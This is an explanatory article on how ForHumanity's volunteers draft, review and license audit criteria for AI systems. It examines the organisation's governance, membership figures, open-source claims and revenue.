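# How ForHumanity's volunteers write audit criteria for AI systems

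## What ForHumanity is and what its volunteers write

ForHumanity is a nonprofit that writes rules for auditing artificial intelligence systems. Ryan Carrier, a former hedge fund manager, founded it in 2016. It is a public charity in the United States and has a sister association, ForHumanity Europe, under French law. Volunteers draft the rules, and outside firms licensed by ForHumanity can then check a company's AI system against them and issue a certificate, normally valid for a year. ForHumanity does not carry out audits itself. It calls the whole programme Independent Audit of AI Systems and the technology it covers "AAA systems", short for AI, algorithmic and autonomous systems. The term covers much more than chatbots. ForHumanity's *Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement v1.0* (2026), a set of requirements for organisations that buy AI, counts any set of rules for calculation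 or problem-solving as an algorithm.

### Carrier and the founding

Carrier spent 25 years in finance. According to ForHumanity's official biography, *Ryan Carrier*, he worked in Standard & Poor's index business, on an emerging-markets database at the International Finance Corporation (part of the World Bank Group), and at the Australian bank Macquarie. He then ran his own hedge fund, Nautical Capital, which used AI to manage money.

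Carrier tells the story of the founding in a podcast interview, Pondering AI's *Auditing AI with Ryan Carrier*. He said he "survived" the hedge fund but did not thrive at it, and by 2016 he was winding it up. That year Microsoft's chatbot Tay turned racist within a day, and Carrier also recalls the worry over Facebook's influence on elections. His sons were four and six. He came from a trade in which everyone thinks about risk, and he was looking at an industry that seemed to think about it very little. That scared him enough to start a charity with "no money and no plan". He had only a mission statement, which was to examine the downside risks of AI and reduce them as far as possible. He reasoned that the benefits already had plenty of promoters.

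ForHumanity first wrote about audit slightly later, in 2017, and has made it the main business ever since, according to its *Audit Manual for Independent Audit of AI Systems v1.5* (2023). Carrier, Potkewitz and colleagues (2021) still described the organisation as unfunded in *Comments of ForHumanity In the Matter of Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, a submission to the US standards agency NIST.

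### The financial-audit model

ForHumanity openly copies its design from financial audit. In the United States, a private body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, writes the rules for company accounts. Independent audit firms check the accounts against those rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, makes the rules compulsory for companies that sell shares to the public. Investors can rely on a company's accounts without visiting it because the firm that checked them neither wrote the rules nor prepared the figures.

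Carrier and colleagues compare AI developers who want to manage their own risks with companies before 1973, when they say the modern accounting rules began. Carrier told Pondering AI that companies adopted those rules voluntarily for a few years before the SEC made reporting under them compulsory. He hopes the same will happen in AI, since many governments will never approve a particular set of audit rules.

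The parallel is weaker than he suggests. US securities law had required listed companies to publish audited accounts since the 1930s, so the rule-writers of 1973 were writing for companies that already had to buy audits. Most AI systems don't have to be audited. The work differs too, because financial auditors examine figures, while AI auditors, as ForHumanity acknowledges in the manual, mostly examine processes: who decided what, on what evidence, and whether anyone acted on it.

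As a warning, Carrier usually cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that advised the energy company Enron on how to move risks off its balance sheet and then audited the result. He calls this grading your own homework. ForHumanity's licence terms therefore forbid a firm from advising and auditing the same client within 12 months. They also forbid auditors and advisers from referring clients to each other too regularly, because the two might grow comfortable with each other's work.

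### Six roles

ForHumanity divides the work of certification among six parties in the manual.

| Role | What it does | Main constraint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criteria writer (ForHumanity) | Writes and updates the rules, trains and examines individual auditors, licenses the rules to firms | Must stay independent of auditors and advisers, and defers to governments over the rules |
| Certification body | Employs certified auditors, judges the evidence, grants or refuses the certificate | Is liable for false certificates and may sell its audit client no other service |
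| Paid adviser ("pre-audit service provider") | Helps a client prepare, under a private contract | Cannot certify, and cannot audit its own client |
| Audited organisation | Builds the controls, discloses the system, supplies the evidence | Answers for whatever it fails to disclose |
| Accreditation service | Checks that certification bodies have the skill and money for the job | Needs government approval |
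| Government or regulator | Makes and enforces the law, accepts or rejects proposed rules | Is democratically elected, in ForHumanity's description |

The volunteers belong in the first row. As volunteers, they do not visit companies, assess evidence or sign certificates. Under the terms in ForHumanity's *Independent Audit of AI Systems*, they donate their time and their editorial comments, and ForHumanity may license the result to firms that earn money from audits, advice or software.

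Under this arrangement, ForHumanity does not conduct individual audits, though it inspects samples of the auditors' working papers and hears appeals about the rules. Licensees owe it fees when they earn revenue from its rules, and prospective auditors pay it for certification. No fee depends on whether a particular company passes, but ForHumanity gains when more companies buy audits against its rules. It therefore has a financial interest when it argues that such audits should be compulsory.

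The volunteers' main product is the certification scheme, a full set of requirements for one law or subject. There are schemes for the EU's data protection law (the GDPR), Britain's Children's Code, New York City's rules on bias in hiring software, and cybersecurity. Work on the EU's AI Act began on 28 April 2021, according to ForHumanity's *EU AI Act*, and produced one scheme for providers, who develop a system and put it on the market, and another for deployers, who use it. A general scheme, ForHumanity's *CORE AAA System Governance*, is a prerequisite for all the others. A company whose high-risk system handles personal data in Europe needs both the AI Act and GDPR certificates, because ForHumanity thinks it nonsensical to certify compliance with one law and ignore the other.

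Some of the volunteers' writing contains no binding rules. *Necessity Assessment Body of Knowledge & Template* (Leong and Chung, 2026) gives organisations a form for deciding whether they need an AI system at all. Another contributor, Kaye Grant, tried out the form in the field. ForHumanity's *Body of Knowledge (BOK)* collects examples of good and bad evidence for auditors to study, in forums hosted by volunteers.

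### What a criterion looks like

An audit criterion is one written requirement that an auditor checks. ForHumanity publishes criteria in catalogues, as tables with one column for the text and another for the kind of evidence that proves compliance. For example, a criterion in the 2026 procurement catalogue requires top management to "train and educate the procurement team as a Persona 2 learner" and record the completion in a training log. Its evidence column reads "internal log, register, or database". ForHumanity's *AI Literacy Learning Objectives* (2025) sorts learners into five groups, called personas, and Persona 2 means employees whom an AI system affects.

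Longer criteria follow a pattern. They first list what to take into account, such as the organisation's code of ethics, and whom to consult, often the lawyers. They then name the team responsible, followed by the word "shall", the task, and the document in which the team must record its conclusion. The document matters most to an auditor, who needs something to ask for.

ForHumanity wants every criterion to be binary, so that an organisation either meets it or does not. It explains on its Independent Audit of AI Systems page that the auditor is liable for a wrong certificate, so a cautious auditor applying a vague rule will presume that the company has failed it. A clear rule therefore protects the company as well as the public. Binary criteria also rule out partial certification, so a company with even one unmet requirement is not certified. Carrier and colleagues also want criteria to be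 measurable and implementable.

How much certainty a yes-or-no criterion provides depends on what it covers. Many criteria in the procurement catalogue require a team to "establish metrics, measurements, and thresholds" for something, but leave the level to the team. Similarly, the catalogue defines adverse impact by the rate at which a system selects people from a given group, but the organisation's own ethics committee decides whether to flag rates below 70, 80 or 90 per cent. An auditor can determine whether a threshold exists, but binary criteria of this kind don't test whether it is a good one.

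ForHumanity often writes "Relevant Legal Frameworks" in its criteria instead of naming a statute, so that one text can serve many countries. This also keeps the criteria from going out of date when a law is amended. The organisation being audited then has the difficult job of finding out which laws apply, and the auditor has to judge whether it did so properly.

### SHALL, SHOULD and MAY

Three verbs tell an organisation how much freedom it has, and ForHumanity attaches different evidence to each in the manual.

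SHALL marks a requirement. ForHumanity uses it where a law or regulator demands something, or where it considers a protection for people non-negotiable, provided that compliance is feasible. The auditor accepts only evidence that the organisation has met the requirement.

SHOULD marks a criterion as a recommendation, and an organization can pass it in two ways. Suppose that, under one criterion, an employer should retest its hiring software every quarter. The employer can pass with four test reports, or with a memo in which it acknowledges the risk of testing once a year and explains why it finds that risk tolerable.

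MAY means the organisation is free to choose, and ForHumanity takes no position on the choice. The organisation must still record its choice and the arguments for and against it, and the choice can bring further requirements.

Criteria that use SHALL, SHOULD or MAY therefore all produce documents and fit the binary scheme, but they do not give the public the same assurance. A reader can infer from a certificate that the auditor found every SHALL criterion met. For each SHOULD criterion, she can infer only that the company either followed the advice or explained in writing why it had not. The 2026 procurement guidance drops MAY from its definitions and is vaguer about SHOULD, which auditors are to evaluate "in context".

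The 2023 manual lists six kinds of evidence: contracts, past correspondence, internal logs, internal procedure manuals, public disclosures and physical testing. The 2026 guidance adds employee handbooks and diagrams. A procedure manual must be detailed enough to show that staff work by it, so a high-level policy statement does not qualify. For a contested decision, the auditor looks for minutes of the debate, the trade-offs people weighed and the risk they agreed to accept. Physical testing can mean watching the organisation restore its data from a backup, or inspecting network traffic to see whether it is encrypted. A certification body may ask for stronger evidence than the catalogue specifies, but not for weaker evidence.

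### An example: automation bias

Automation bias is the habit of trusting a machine too readily. ForHumanity's *Combatting Automation Bias* (2023) describes a person who accepts a computer's answer as correct and ignores, or never looks for, information against it. The paper also argues that better systems can make the habit worse. Someone who hears that a model is 80 per cent accurate knows that it is wrong one time in five, and keeps asking questions. At 99.99 per cent that doubt fades, although the model still makes errors.

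The legal starting point is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists as one of the article's sub-requirements that the people overseeing a system remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on its output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe the duty more narrowly, saying that providers must enable that awareness.

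ForHumanity turned this into a duty to train overseers. According to its manual, the Act requires them to be "trained in how to overcome Automation Bias", which is more than Article 14 requires on this point. The manual dates from 2023, a year before the Act became law. Article 4 of the final Act requires providers and deployers to teach their staff about AI in general. But training specifically against automation bias is ForHumanity's remedy, and a provider might comply with Article 14 in other ways, perhaps with warnings on the overseer's screen. The 2023 paper itself lists transparency, disclosure, pause buttons and nudges alongside training.

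The course is for everyone who oversees the system, including people whose input it needs to finish a task (humans "in the loop"), people who supervise while it runs by itself ("on the loop") and people with the authority to stop or overrule it ("in command"). The course is one of a set of awareness courses that take roughly two to three hours a year at a minimum. Staff learn to notice the bias in themselves and to follow their own organisation's procedure for dealing with it. The organisation must be able to trace completion for every team member.

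In the 2026 procurement catalogue, the closest published wording comes from the training criteria already described and from one on human oversight. The latter tells a buyer's expert team to set measures for the overseers' training, for a log of their interventions and for monitoring how they work with the system. It does not name automation bias. Taken together with the manual, these criteria suggest what an auditor would ask to see:

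- a list of the people who oversee the system, and the training log with a completed course against each name
- the course material, and the written procedure for staff who doubt an output
- the log of human interventions, with the occasions on which someone stopped or overruled the system
- if doubts remain, an interview with one of the overseers

An outside body, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), has arrived at much the same remedy. Its May 2026 checklist (EDPS, 2026) covers whether user training addresses automation bias and includes exercises based on known failures of such systems. Checking for these exercises gives better evidence of skill than a training log, which shows only that people took a course. They may still approve whatever the system proposes. The intervention log is more informative but needs interpretation, because an overseer who has overruled no outputs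 all year may have an excellent system or may have stopped checking it.

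## How a criterion is drafted, reviewed and changed

Criteria like the ones on automation bias begin as volunteers' proposals. In an interview with Luca Brunner, managing director of the Swiss foundation CognitiveValley, Carrier explained how he wanted the process to work. The interview is undated, but Carrier spoke of 2030 as ten years away, so it probably took place around 2020. He was describing a plan for an organisation that consisted of one person in March 2020, as he later said in AI Data & Analytics Network's *Interview with Ryan Carrier, The Executive Director and Founder of ForHumanity*.

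### The plan of about 2020

The plan was for ForHumanity to employ full-time curators to run the discussion in its five subjects: ethics, bias, privacy, trust and cybersecurity. The discussion would take place in Slack, a workplace chat service, where people could join late and read what they had missed. Each curator would also hold public office hours at fixed times during the week, in time zones around the world. Carrier thought little of initiatives that wait for people to join, so he wanted curators to seek out experts in universities, companies, law and legislatures. ForHumanity would hold curators accountable for the diversity of views they brought in.

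A rule would then go through six steps:

1. The community discusses a broad topic in the open.
2. The curator, or anyone else, proposes a rule.
3. The community questions and rewords the proposal, with case studies or new definitions where they help.
4. Members debate the settled wording, and ForHumanity keeps a record of the consensus arguments and of the dissent.
5. Once the curator feels that the community has reached consensus, the rule goes to a governing board in a quarterly batch.
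6. The board reads both sides and votes.

After the vote, the curator had to keep trying to reduce the remaining dissent, and the community could amend the rule in the next round.

The plan made clear that the curator decided when there was consensus and the board decided whether the rule took effect. Board members would learn from the record of dissent that a rule had opponents, even if the curator thought the matter settled. This restrained her, but imperfectly, because she also prepared the board's papers.

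### From registration to a locked text

ForHumanity has since described its working process on several web pages, most of them undated and some apparently unfinished. The *Get Involved* page still contains filler text in mock Latin, and the welcome page for new contributors includes a stray note about whose email addresses to insert. The pages are good evidence of how ForHumanity set up the process, but weaker evidence of how volunteers work today.

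In an early essay for Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, Carrier asked people who wanted to join for only a contact address and agreement to a code of conduct. Those who register get an invitation to Slack, a place on the list of contributors, and access to an online voting tool and the spreadsheet that holds the audit rules. People may also register just to look around.

Newcomers start in three Slack channels for announcements, introductions and questions. They then pick a project, using a table from ForHumanity that lists each project's channel and often the version number of its current draft. Some channels serve several schemes. The biometrics channel covered three American laws on biometric and genetic data. Some groups also hold a weekly call.

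Most reviewing takes place in the spreadsheet, a Google Sheet called "Independent Audit of AI Systems". Any member may comment word by word on a criterion, a definition or an explanatory note, and may suggest new criteria. ForHumanity records the comments publicly and encourages people to seek support for the improvements they want. For example, a contributor who thinks a training log is poor evidence against automation bias can comment on those words, propose a practical exercise instead, and ask other members to back the change. ForHumanity considers the suggestions and makes any changes itself, "on an as-needed basis".

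Volunteers probably still work in shared files of this kind. The contents list of ForHumanity's July 2026 procurement guidance links to a Google Docs file, which suggests that at least some drafting has moved from the spreadsheet to ordinary documents.

The voting tool is Loomio, where someone posts a proposal and members vote on it and can give their reasons. ForHumanity reserves it for "audits with formal change criteria" and does not explain on the registration page which audits those are. They may be the schemes that a regulator has approved or is considering, since changes to those schemes have consequences outside the organisation. ForHumanity's public Loomio page describes the audit programme but shows no proposals or votes. The page is also old, as it gives a count of about 390 contributors, while *Risk Management Process* (Carrier and Narayanan, 2022) reported more than 850 in February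 2022. It is therefore unclear how often members have voted since the page was written.

ForHumanity accepts comments until it locks the audit, and then takes no more until the next revision. Every scheme needs a cutoff, because a company can't prepare for an audit, and an auditor can't accept liability for one, while the wording is still changing. Work on the next version can continue while the current one is locked. The welcome page, for example, listed version 1.2 of the criteria for Britain's Children's Code and, separately, a version 1.3 in progress.

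### What happened to consensus and dissent

ForHumanity still uses Slack, open proposals and repeated rounds of comment, as in its first plan. That plan also included paid curators, but ForHumanity now describes itself as an all-volunteer organisation. The Fellows, a smaller group of committed volunteers, now do much of the curators' work. According to ForHumanity, they manage the projects and "the audit criteria review". Some Fellows also draft criteria. Katherine Grillaert, a Fellow and AI governance consultant, writes on her website that she crafts auditable schemes and leads volunteers on a risk management project. The weekly calls partly replace the office hours in the first plan, but ForHumanity does not say whether it schedules the calls for different time zones.

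It is unclear whether the board still votes every quarter. *Authored work acceptable use standards*, ForHumanity's guide to using its logo and brand, describes the board as "the voting body which determines the IAAIS audit standards on a quarterly basis". The guide is undated and was still online in August 2026. But ForHumanity does not mention a quarterly vote in its 2023 audit manual or on the registration page, although both would be natural places to explain how a criterion becomes final. The guide's description may be left over from the original plan.

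It is also unclear who declares consensus. In 2020 this was the curator's job, but ForHumanity names no successor in the manual, on the registration page or in its *Code of Conduct*. The Fellows are the obvious candidates because they run the review, but that may not give them the authority to end it.

On paper, the first plan better protected a contributor whose objection was rejected, because the board would have seen the objection before voting. Under the later arrangement, her comment is public and she may look for allies, but none of those three documents requires anyone to answer the comment, keep it on file or show it to the board. The code of conduct also lists "failure to yield" as unbecoming behaviour. The clause seems aimed at people who take up too much of a discussion, but a group leader could also use it against someone who won't drop an objection.

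A volunteer who disagrees with a criterion can't publish her own altered version. Carrier's 2020 list of hallmarks included "open-source", and people who lose an argument in open-source software can copy the code and publish their own version. ForHumanity now releases its documents under a Creative Commons licence that allows copying with credit but forbids commercial use and altered versions. This protects auditors from competing editions of the same rule, but dissenters have to persuade ForHumanity or write new criteria from the law.

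These gaps matter because ForHumanity bases its authority to write criteria on "the robustness of our crowdsourced, transparent process" (*Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT) Use Case Definitions*, 2026). An outsider can confirm that the process is open to newcomers, but can't follow how a disputed criterion got its final wording without a published record of objections and decisions.

### The EU AI Act group

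The group working on the EU AI Act has the best-documented history. The European Commission published its proposal on 21 April 2021. A week later, volunteers began reading it together for two hours a week, and they then started to draft criteria. Carrier told the AI Data & Analytics Network, apparently in mid-2024, that they had not stopped since and now met for three hours a week.

He said the group went through the law word by word, line by line and definition by definition. At two hours a week without a break, the group would have spent about 330 hours on this by mid-2024, or nearly three hours for each of the final Act's 113 articles. Some of that time went to passages that lawmakers later rewrote.

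For each passage, the volunteers work out what a company would need to do and what document would prove it had done so. Carrier said that where they find no obvious answer in the law, they write a best practice themselves. A scheme can therefore contain both duties that the Act imposes and remedies that the volunteers think sensible, like the compulsory training on automation bias. A company that meets both may be better run, but a reader needs to know which is which before treating a failed criterion as a breach of the law. Carrier said the scheme follows the intent of the law "at least as far as we interpret it".

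The law also kept changing while ForHumanity drafted its criteria. Lawmakers changed the term for an organisation that operates an AI system from "user" in the 2021 proposal to "deployer" in the final Act, and added a chapter on general-purpose models. ForHumanity says it analysed every version. Its welcome page, written while the Act was still a proposal, listed a scheme for providers only, already at version 1.3. It has since added a scheme for deployers.

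The EU's AI Act became law in 2024, and the EU adopted amendments to it on 8 July 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows these changes in a marked-up text. The volunteers now have to compare their criteria with the amended articles.

The volunteers also have to track the harmonised standards that European standards bodies are still writing for the Act. Companies that follow these standards will be legally presumed to comply with it. ForHumanity has some access to that work. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) lists ForHumanity among the civil society groups at the responsible committee's plenary in Copenhagen in November 2025.

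ForHumanity's page for the project lists the start date, the Slack channel (#euregs) and the names of the two schemes, but not the schemes' version numbers or whether ForHumanity has locked them. More than five years after the first meeting, an employer reading the page can't tell whether the criteria are ready to use.

### Hiring software and language models

The hiring group began with a list of what hiring software does rather than a line-by-line reading of the AI Act, because the Act covers employment in only one short entry in its list of high-risk uses. According to ForHumanity's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, the group has met weekly since February 2023 and has defined 62 use cases.

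The group's draft of 20 January 2026 contains 67 use cases, not counting repeats, in 14 categories that run from looking for a job to leaving one. They include software that ranks CVs, personality tests, chair sensors that measure how long workers' breaks last, and systems that recommend dismissals and carry them out. A company identifies the use cases that apply to its software and must meet the criteria attached to those, but not the criteria attached to the others.

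Under this arrangement, the definitions determine which requirements a company faces, so small drafting errors can matter. In the January draft, the list under "Disciplinary Action" mistakenly includes the heading "Reviews & Coaching", along with annual review scoring, mentor matching and a coaching tool. All three appear again under their proper heading. Read literally, the draft could require an employer seeking certification for disciplinary software to meet the criteria for mentor matching. A contributor who noticed the error could fix it with one comment, which is the kind of help ForHumanity asks newcomers for.

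The language-model group, launched in January 2024, also starts by identifying and defining uses. ForHumanity's *LLM/LMM/Digital Workers* describes this work as still under way and gives no total number of uses. The task is harder than in hiring, where a career has fairly predictable stages. The same language model can draft a letter, answer a customer or write software, so a list of its uses may never be complete.

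A group on model risk in finance began only a month later, and ForHumanity's *Projects* says it has already "established" governance to meet the US Federal Reserve's existing guidance on the subject. Volunteers may move faster when a regulator has already written down what it wants. However, these descriptions are undated and come from ForHumanity itself, and the groups may differ in size and effort.

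Carrier put the total for the whole programme at more than 3,400 lines of audit in his early essay, and at more than 7,000 "risk controls, treatments and mitigations" in the interview of about 2024. The two figures may not measure the same thing. The larger one probably also includes many near-copies. ForHumanity lists 11 privacy schemes, and six of them are GDPR schemes for the EU or Britain, whose laws share most of their wording. The hiring draft also warns that criteria may recur under different use cases. So 7,000 is a fair measure of how much text the volunteers have produced, but the number of distinct requirements must be much smaller.

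### Changes after locking

After auditors start using a set of criteria, a criterion may prove impossible to meet or wrong. ForHumanity's 2023 manual lets a certification body or an audited organisation seek a quick remedy by appealing to ForHumanity's executive team to have the criterion amended or suspended. The Executive Director responds to every appeal and may convene a small panel of Fellows, who must have no conflict of interest.

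The manual lists three considerations for the decision: the best interest of humanity, the audited organisation's ability to reduce its risks, and the certification body's ability to reduce the risk it takes on by certifying. The appellant receives the outcome in writing. ForHumanity may also apply the outcome to everyone who uses the audit until a formal update amends the text. An appeal has effect for one year, which is also the normal life of a certificate, and only ForHumanity can extend it.

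The manual offers this remedy to the companies and auditors who work under the rules, but not to contributors or to members of the public harmed by a certified system. Companies and auditors will mostly want a criterion relaxed, and two of the three considerations concern their own risks. A volunteer who thinks a locked criterion is too weak has to wait until the next revision to argue for a stronger one.

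Under the manual, if a government or regulator has approved a scheme's criteria, that body has sole discretion over any change to them. ForHumanity can submit new wording that its volunteers have agreed on, but the wording has no effect until the regulator accepts it. For other schemes, ForHumanity itself announces the date of the change. The manual does not explain how the regulator's control fits with ForHumanity's power to suspend a criterion on appeal. If the regulator has sole discretion, ForHumanity would presumably need its consent to suspend a criterion in an approved scheme.

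Revision also depends on someone noticing that the law has changed. ForHumanity says in the procurement guidance that it will periodically recheck which AI systems are illegal in 12 jurisdictions. The hiring draft shows why such checks are needed. It lists an "AI Liability Framework" as one of three sets of obligations that govern hiring tools in the EU. The phrase probably refers to the proposed AI Liability Directive. The Commission announced in February 2025, nearly a year before the date on the draft, that it would withdraw that proposal.

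A certified company has until its next annual audit to comply with a changed criterion, so a certificate issued the day before a change can remain valid for almost a year under the old wording. ForHumanity sends changes to its certified auditors and licensees. The certified company is responsible for finding out about them itself, although its certification body may choose to tell it.

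## Who takes part and who decides

Carrier told Pondering AI that ForHumanity is an authority on writing audit rules because it has done this work for five years and because 2,500 people from 98 countries can contribute. This is the most recent membership figure. The interview is undated, but it probably took place in 2025, because Carrier spoke of the Biden administration in the past tense and of August 2026 as still ahead.

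### From one person to 2,500

Carrier told the AI Data & Analytics Network that in March 2020 ForHumanity was one person. But Steve Banowit had joined the board in 2017, according to *Board*, ForHumanity's page of directors' biographies, so Carrier presumably meant that he was the only one doing the work.

The first count of volunteers is in an undated GoFundMe appeal, where ForHumanity cited over 100 contributors and 23 Fellows. It probably wrote the appeal after March 2020 and before it put the total at over 390 on its Loomio page, apparently in 2021. In September 2021, Carrier and colleagues gave NIST three different totals in one document: over 400, over 450 and over 500. They may have reused older passages while the membership was growing fast.

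| Date | Members | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 2020 | 1 | Carrier, to the AI Data & Analytics Network |
| Probably late 2020 or early 2021 | Over 100, with 23 Fellows | ForHumanity, fundraising appeal |
| Probably 2021 | Over 390 | ForHumanity, Loomio page |
| September 2021 | Over 400, 450 or 500, from 46 countries | Carrier and colleagues |
| February 2022 | Over 850 | Carrier and Narayanan |
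| August 2023 | Over 1,500 | ForHumanity, audit manual |
| Probably summer 2024 | Over 2,200, from 98 countries | Carrier, to the AI Data & Analytics Network |
| Probably 2025 | 2,500, from 98 countries | Carrier, to Pondering AI |

All these figures come from ForHumanity or its officers. A partner page, Purdue University's *ForHumanity*, mentions hundreds of contributors "from all walks of life", but the wording, which includes a hashtag, looks like ForHumanity's own publicity. The number of countries stayed at 98 while the membership grew by about 300, so either the new members all came from countries already counted or Carrier was repeating an old figure.

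### Registered members and regular drafters

The totals count registrations, and ForHumanity lets people register "just to explore". Someone who signed up in 2021 and never opened the spreadsheet counts the same as someone who has joined the weekly AI Act call since then. The registration page does not mention removing inactive members. Unless ForHumanity does so, the total can keep rising while fewer people do the work.

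ForHumanity does not say how many people draft regularly, so any estimate is a guess. Its list of projects has 13 entries besides the one for the programme as a whole. If each project had ten regular volunteers and nobody worked on more than one, about 130 people would be drafting regularly, or 5 per cent of the 2,500. The real number could be well below that, since keen volunteers tend to join several projects.

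The names on ForHumanity's documents also suggest a small core. Five people signed the submission to NIST: Carrier, three Fellows and the general counsel. One of the Fellows, Sundar Narayanan, also co-wrote the 2022 paper on risk management and is listed on the board page. But title pages leave out people who only comment in the spreadsheet. In *The Rise of the Ethics Committee*, Carrier (2021) thanked three people by name and two whole Slack teams.

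Carrier also told the AI Data & Analytics Network that more than 1,600 people had joined ForHumanity's training centre. Some of these students may draft criteria as well, but enrolling on a course is not evidence that they do.

ForHumanity's members come from 98 countries, but there is no public breakdown of how many are in each. They could be spread evenly, or most could be in the United States and Europe, with only one or two in most other countries. This matters for the privacy schemes that ForHumanity has written for Brazil, India and Bermuda, where local lawyers would be most likely to notice a misreading of the law.

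ForHumanity wrote in the fundraising appeal that its volunteers came from universities, law, companies and the public sector. The board page gives more detail, but only about seven people. Five of them earn at least part of their living by advising organisations on subjects such as AI ethics, compliance and inclusion. Shea Brown, for example, runs a consultancy on the ethical use of AI and teaches physics and astronomy at the University of Iowa. Two of the five, Cari Miller and Jo Stansfield, are also ForHumanity Certified Auditors.

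Consultants know what companies can realistically do, which helps them write feasible rules. They also stand to earn more if the rules call for extra committees, courses and documents. ForHumanity's manual requires the organisation to be independent of auditors and paid advisers, but the contributors' code of conduct has no rule on conflicts of interest. A volunteer can propose a requirement that her own firm would be paid to satisfy, and the code does not require her to disclose that interest.

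### The Fellows

ForHumanity describes the Fellows as contributors with "an extraordinary commitment to advancing the mission". They manage projects, review criteria and help newcomers settle in, and they are responsible for keeping the criteria current.

On its Fellows' page, ForHumanity asks visitors whether they will be the next Fellow, but does not explain how someone becomes one. The page mentions no application, nomination, vote or term of office, and does not give the number of Fellows. The last available figure is the 23 in the fundraising appeal, from when ForHumanity's total membership was about a twentieth of its later size.

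How Fellows are selected matters because they "regularly elect, from within their ranks, the majority of directors", which would mean at least four on a board of seven. Other contributors have no vote in this election, however long they have been drafting. If Carrier or the board appoints the Fellows, the leadership chooses its own voters, and if existing Fellows choose new ones, the group controls its own membership. Either way, most of the 2,500 members have no direct say in who runs ForHumanity.

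It is also hard to check how the elections work in practice. The undated board page lists Carrier, Banowit, Enrico Panai, Brown, Narayanan, Miller and Stansfield, but only Stansfield's biography mentions being elected. ForHumanity's tax return for 2024 lists five directors: Carrier, Banowit, Panai, Adam Leon Smith and Jacqueline Hughes. Directors have evidently come and gone, but the board page gives no election dates.

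### Carrier's powers

Carrier is both Executive Director and chairman of the board. According to his ForHumanity biography, he is responsible for running the organisation day to day and for "the overall process of Independent Audit". He also answers appeals against criteria and is president of ForHumanity Europe.

A board with an elected majority could outvote Carrier, but ForHumanity does not explain on its board or Fellows pages whether the directors can dismiss him. According to the 2024 return, which Siviq republishes on its website of nonprofit data, Carrier worked 60 hours a week, while the other four directors averaged four hours each, without pay. They therefore probably depend on him for most of what they know about the organisation.

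ForHumanity's chief executive chairs the body that supervises him. Small charities often let their founder hold both posts, usually because nobody else has the time, but ForHumanity is stricter with the companies it wants to certify. In its manual, it recommends committees as a protection against relying on one person and against decisions that nobody questions. If a company gives a committee's duties to one officer instead, the certification report should note the increased risk. By that standard, ForHumanity should disclose the risk in its own arrangement.

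### Warnings, exclusion and reinstatement

The ForHumanity code of conduct allows either the Executive Director or the board to exclude anyone. The listed offences include slurs, offensive language, mocking other members and failing to deliver promised work on time. Some offenders may get a warning first, and ForHumanity closes their accounts if they do not correct the problem. ForHumanity can exclude people immediately for serious breaches, but the code does not specify which breaches are serious.

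A person excluded by Carrier may appeal to the board, and a person excluded by the board may appeal to Carrier. The two are not separate enough for this to be a reasonable safeguard. Carrier chairs the board, and under another clause he makes exclusion decisions "in consultation with" it, so the directors who hear an appeal may have already advised on the original decision.

The code doesn't require Carrier to step aside from such an appeal. ForHumanity's manual does forbid conflicts of interest when companies and auditors appeal against a criterion, and it would be easy to extend that rule to contributors' appeals. The code also doesn't require ForHumanity to publish its decisions, so outsiders can't tell how often it has excluded anyone, or why.

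### Donated text and paid licences

Under the code, ForHumanity treats what contributors donate as its intellectual property, unless a contract states otherwise. The code does not mention copyright or specify whether volunteers may reuse their own paragraphs elsewhere.

ForHumanity then sells the right to use the criteria in business. Its manual describes four types of licence:

- for firms that audit or give paid advice
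- for makers of software and online platforms
- for commercial teaching
- for universities, which may use the material in research and offer the certification course commercially

Anyone who uses a scheme as the basis of work for a client needs a licence if they receive money or anything else in return. The licensee must also have a certified auditor on staff to issue certificates or provide services.

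These terms apply to the volunteers too. Suppose a freelance consultant spends two years helping to write the hiring criteria. Before she can use them to prepare a paying client for an audit, she needs a licence from ForHumanity and its auditor certificate, which requires a fee and an exam. She may still find this worthwhile, because she will know the criteria better than her competitors do.

It is less clear whether a company needs a licence to apply the criteria to its own systems. The manual requires one for work with clients, but Carrier told the AI Data & Analytics Network that some groups license the material "to become compliant themselves".

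### Is it open source?

Carrier's biography describes how ForHumanity determines best practices as an "open-source, crowd-sourced process". "Open source" normally refers to a licence that lets people alter the work and use it for any purpose, including business, under the definition maintained by the Open Source Initiative. ForHumanity's Creative Commons licence forbids both alteration and business use, so the text is not open source. Carrier's report on ethics committees already carried the same licence in April 2021.

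The term "open source" fits the way the criteria are drafted better than it fits the text itself. Anyone can register and comment, much as in many open-source projects, although ForHumanity decides what goes in. "Free to read and open to comment" would be more accurate. The public still has more access to the criteria than to most ISO standards, which the International Organization for Standardization sells.

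Both restrictions have reasonable justifications. The ban on commercial use lets ForHumanity charge the firms that profit from the volunteers' work, and according to the manual, the fees allow it to maintain the schemes and train auditors. The ban on altered versions keeps the text uniform. Without it, audit firms could soften the criteria their clients found hardest, and two certificates with the same name could mean different things. ForHumanity also gives all licensees the same terms and refuses to negotiate, so a large audit firm cannot bargain its way out of the rules on independence.

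The uniformity argument is weaker than the fee argument. ForHumanity could let people alter the text but forbid them to use its name or certification marks on altered versions, as many open-source projects do. Readers could then tell a genuine ForHumanity audit from an imitation, and dissenting volunteers could publish their own version. The strength of the fee argument depends on how much money the fees bring in.

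### What the fees bring in

Very little so far. ForHumanity's 2024 tax return also gives its receipts for the four previous years.

| Year | Gifts | Fees for services | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2020 | $1,300 | none reported | $1,300 |
| 2021 | $13,450 | $17,000 | $30,450 |
| 2022 | $13,002 | $23,041 | $36,043 |
| 2023 | $70,000 | $25,124 | $95,124 |
| 2024 | $12,000 | $17,137 | $29,137 |

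The return combines licence fees with other service income, probably including what students pay for certification, so the $17,137 is an upper limit on the American charity's licence income in 2024. It does not cover ForHumanity Europe. PlainCharity's *FORHUMANITY INC*, a listing based on the US tax authority's register, gives the same total revenue for the charity, rounded to $29,000.

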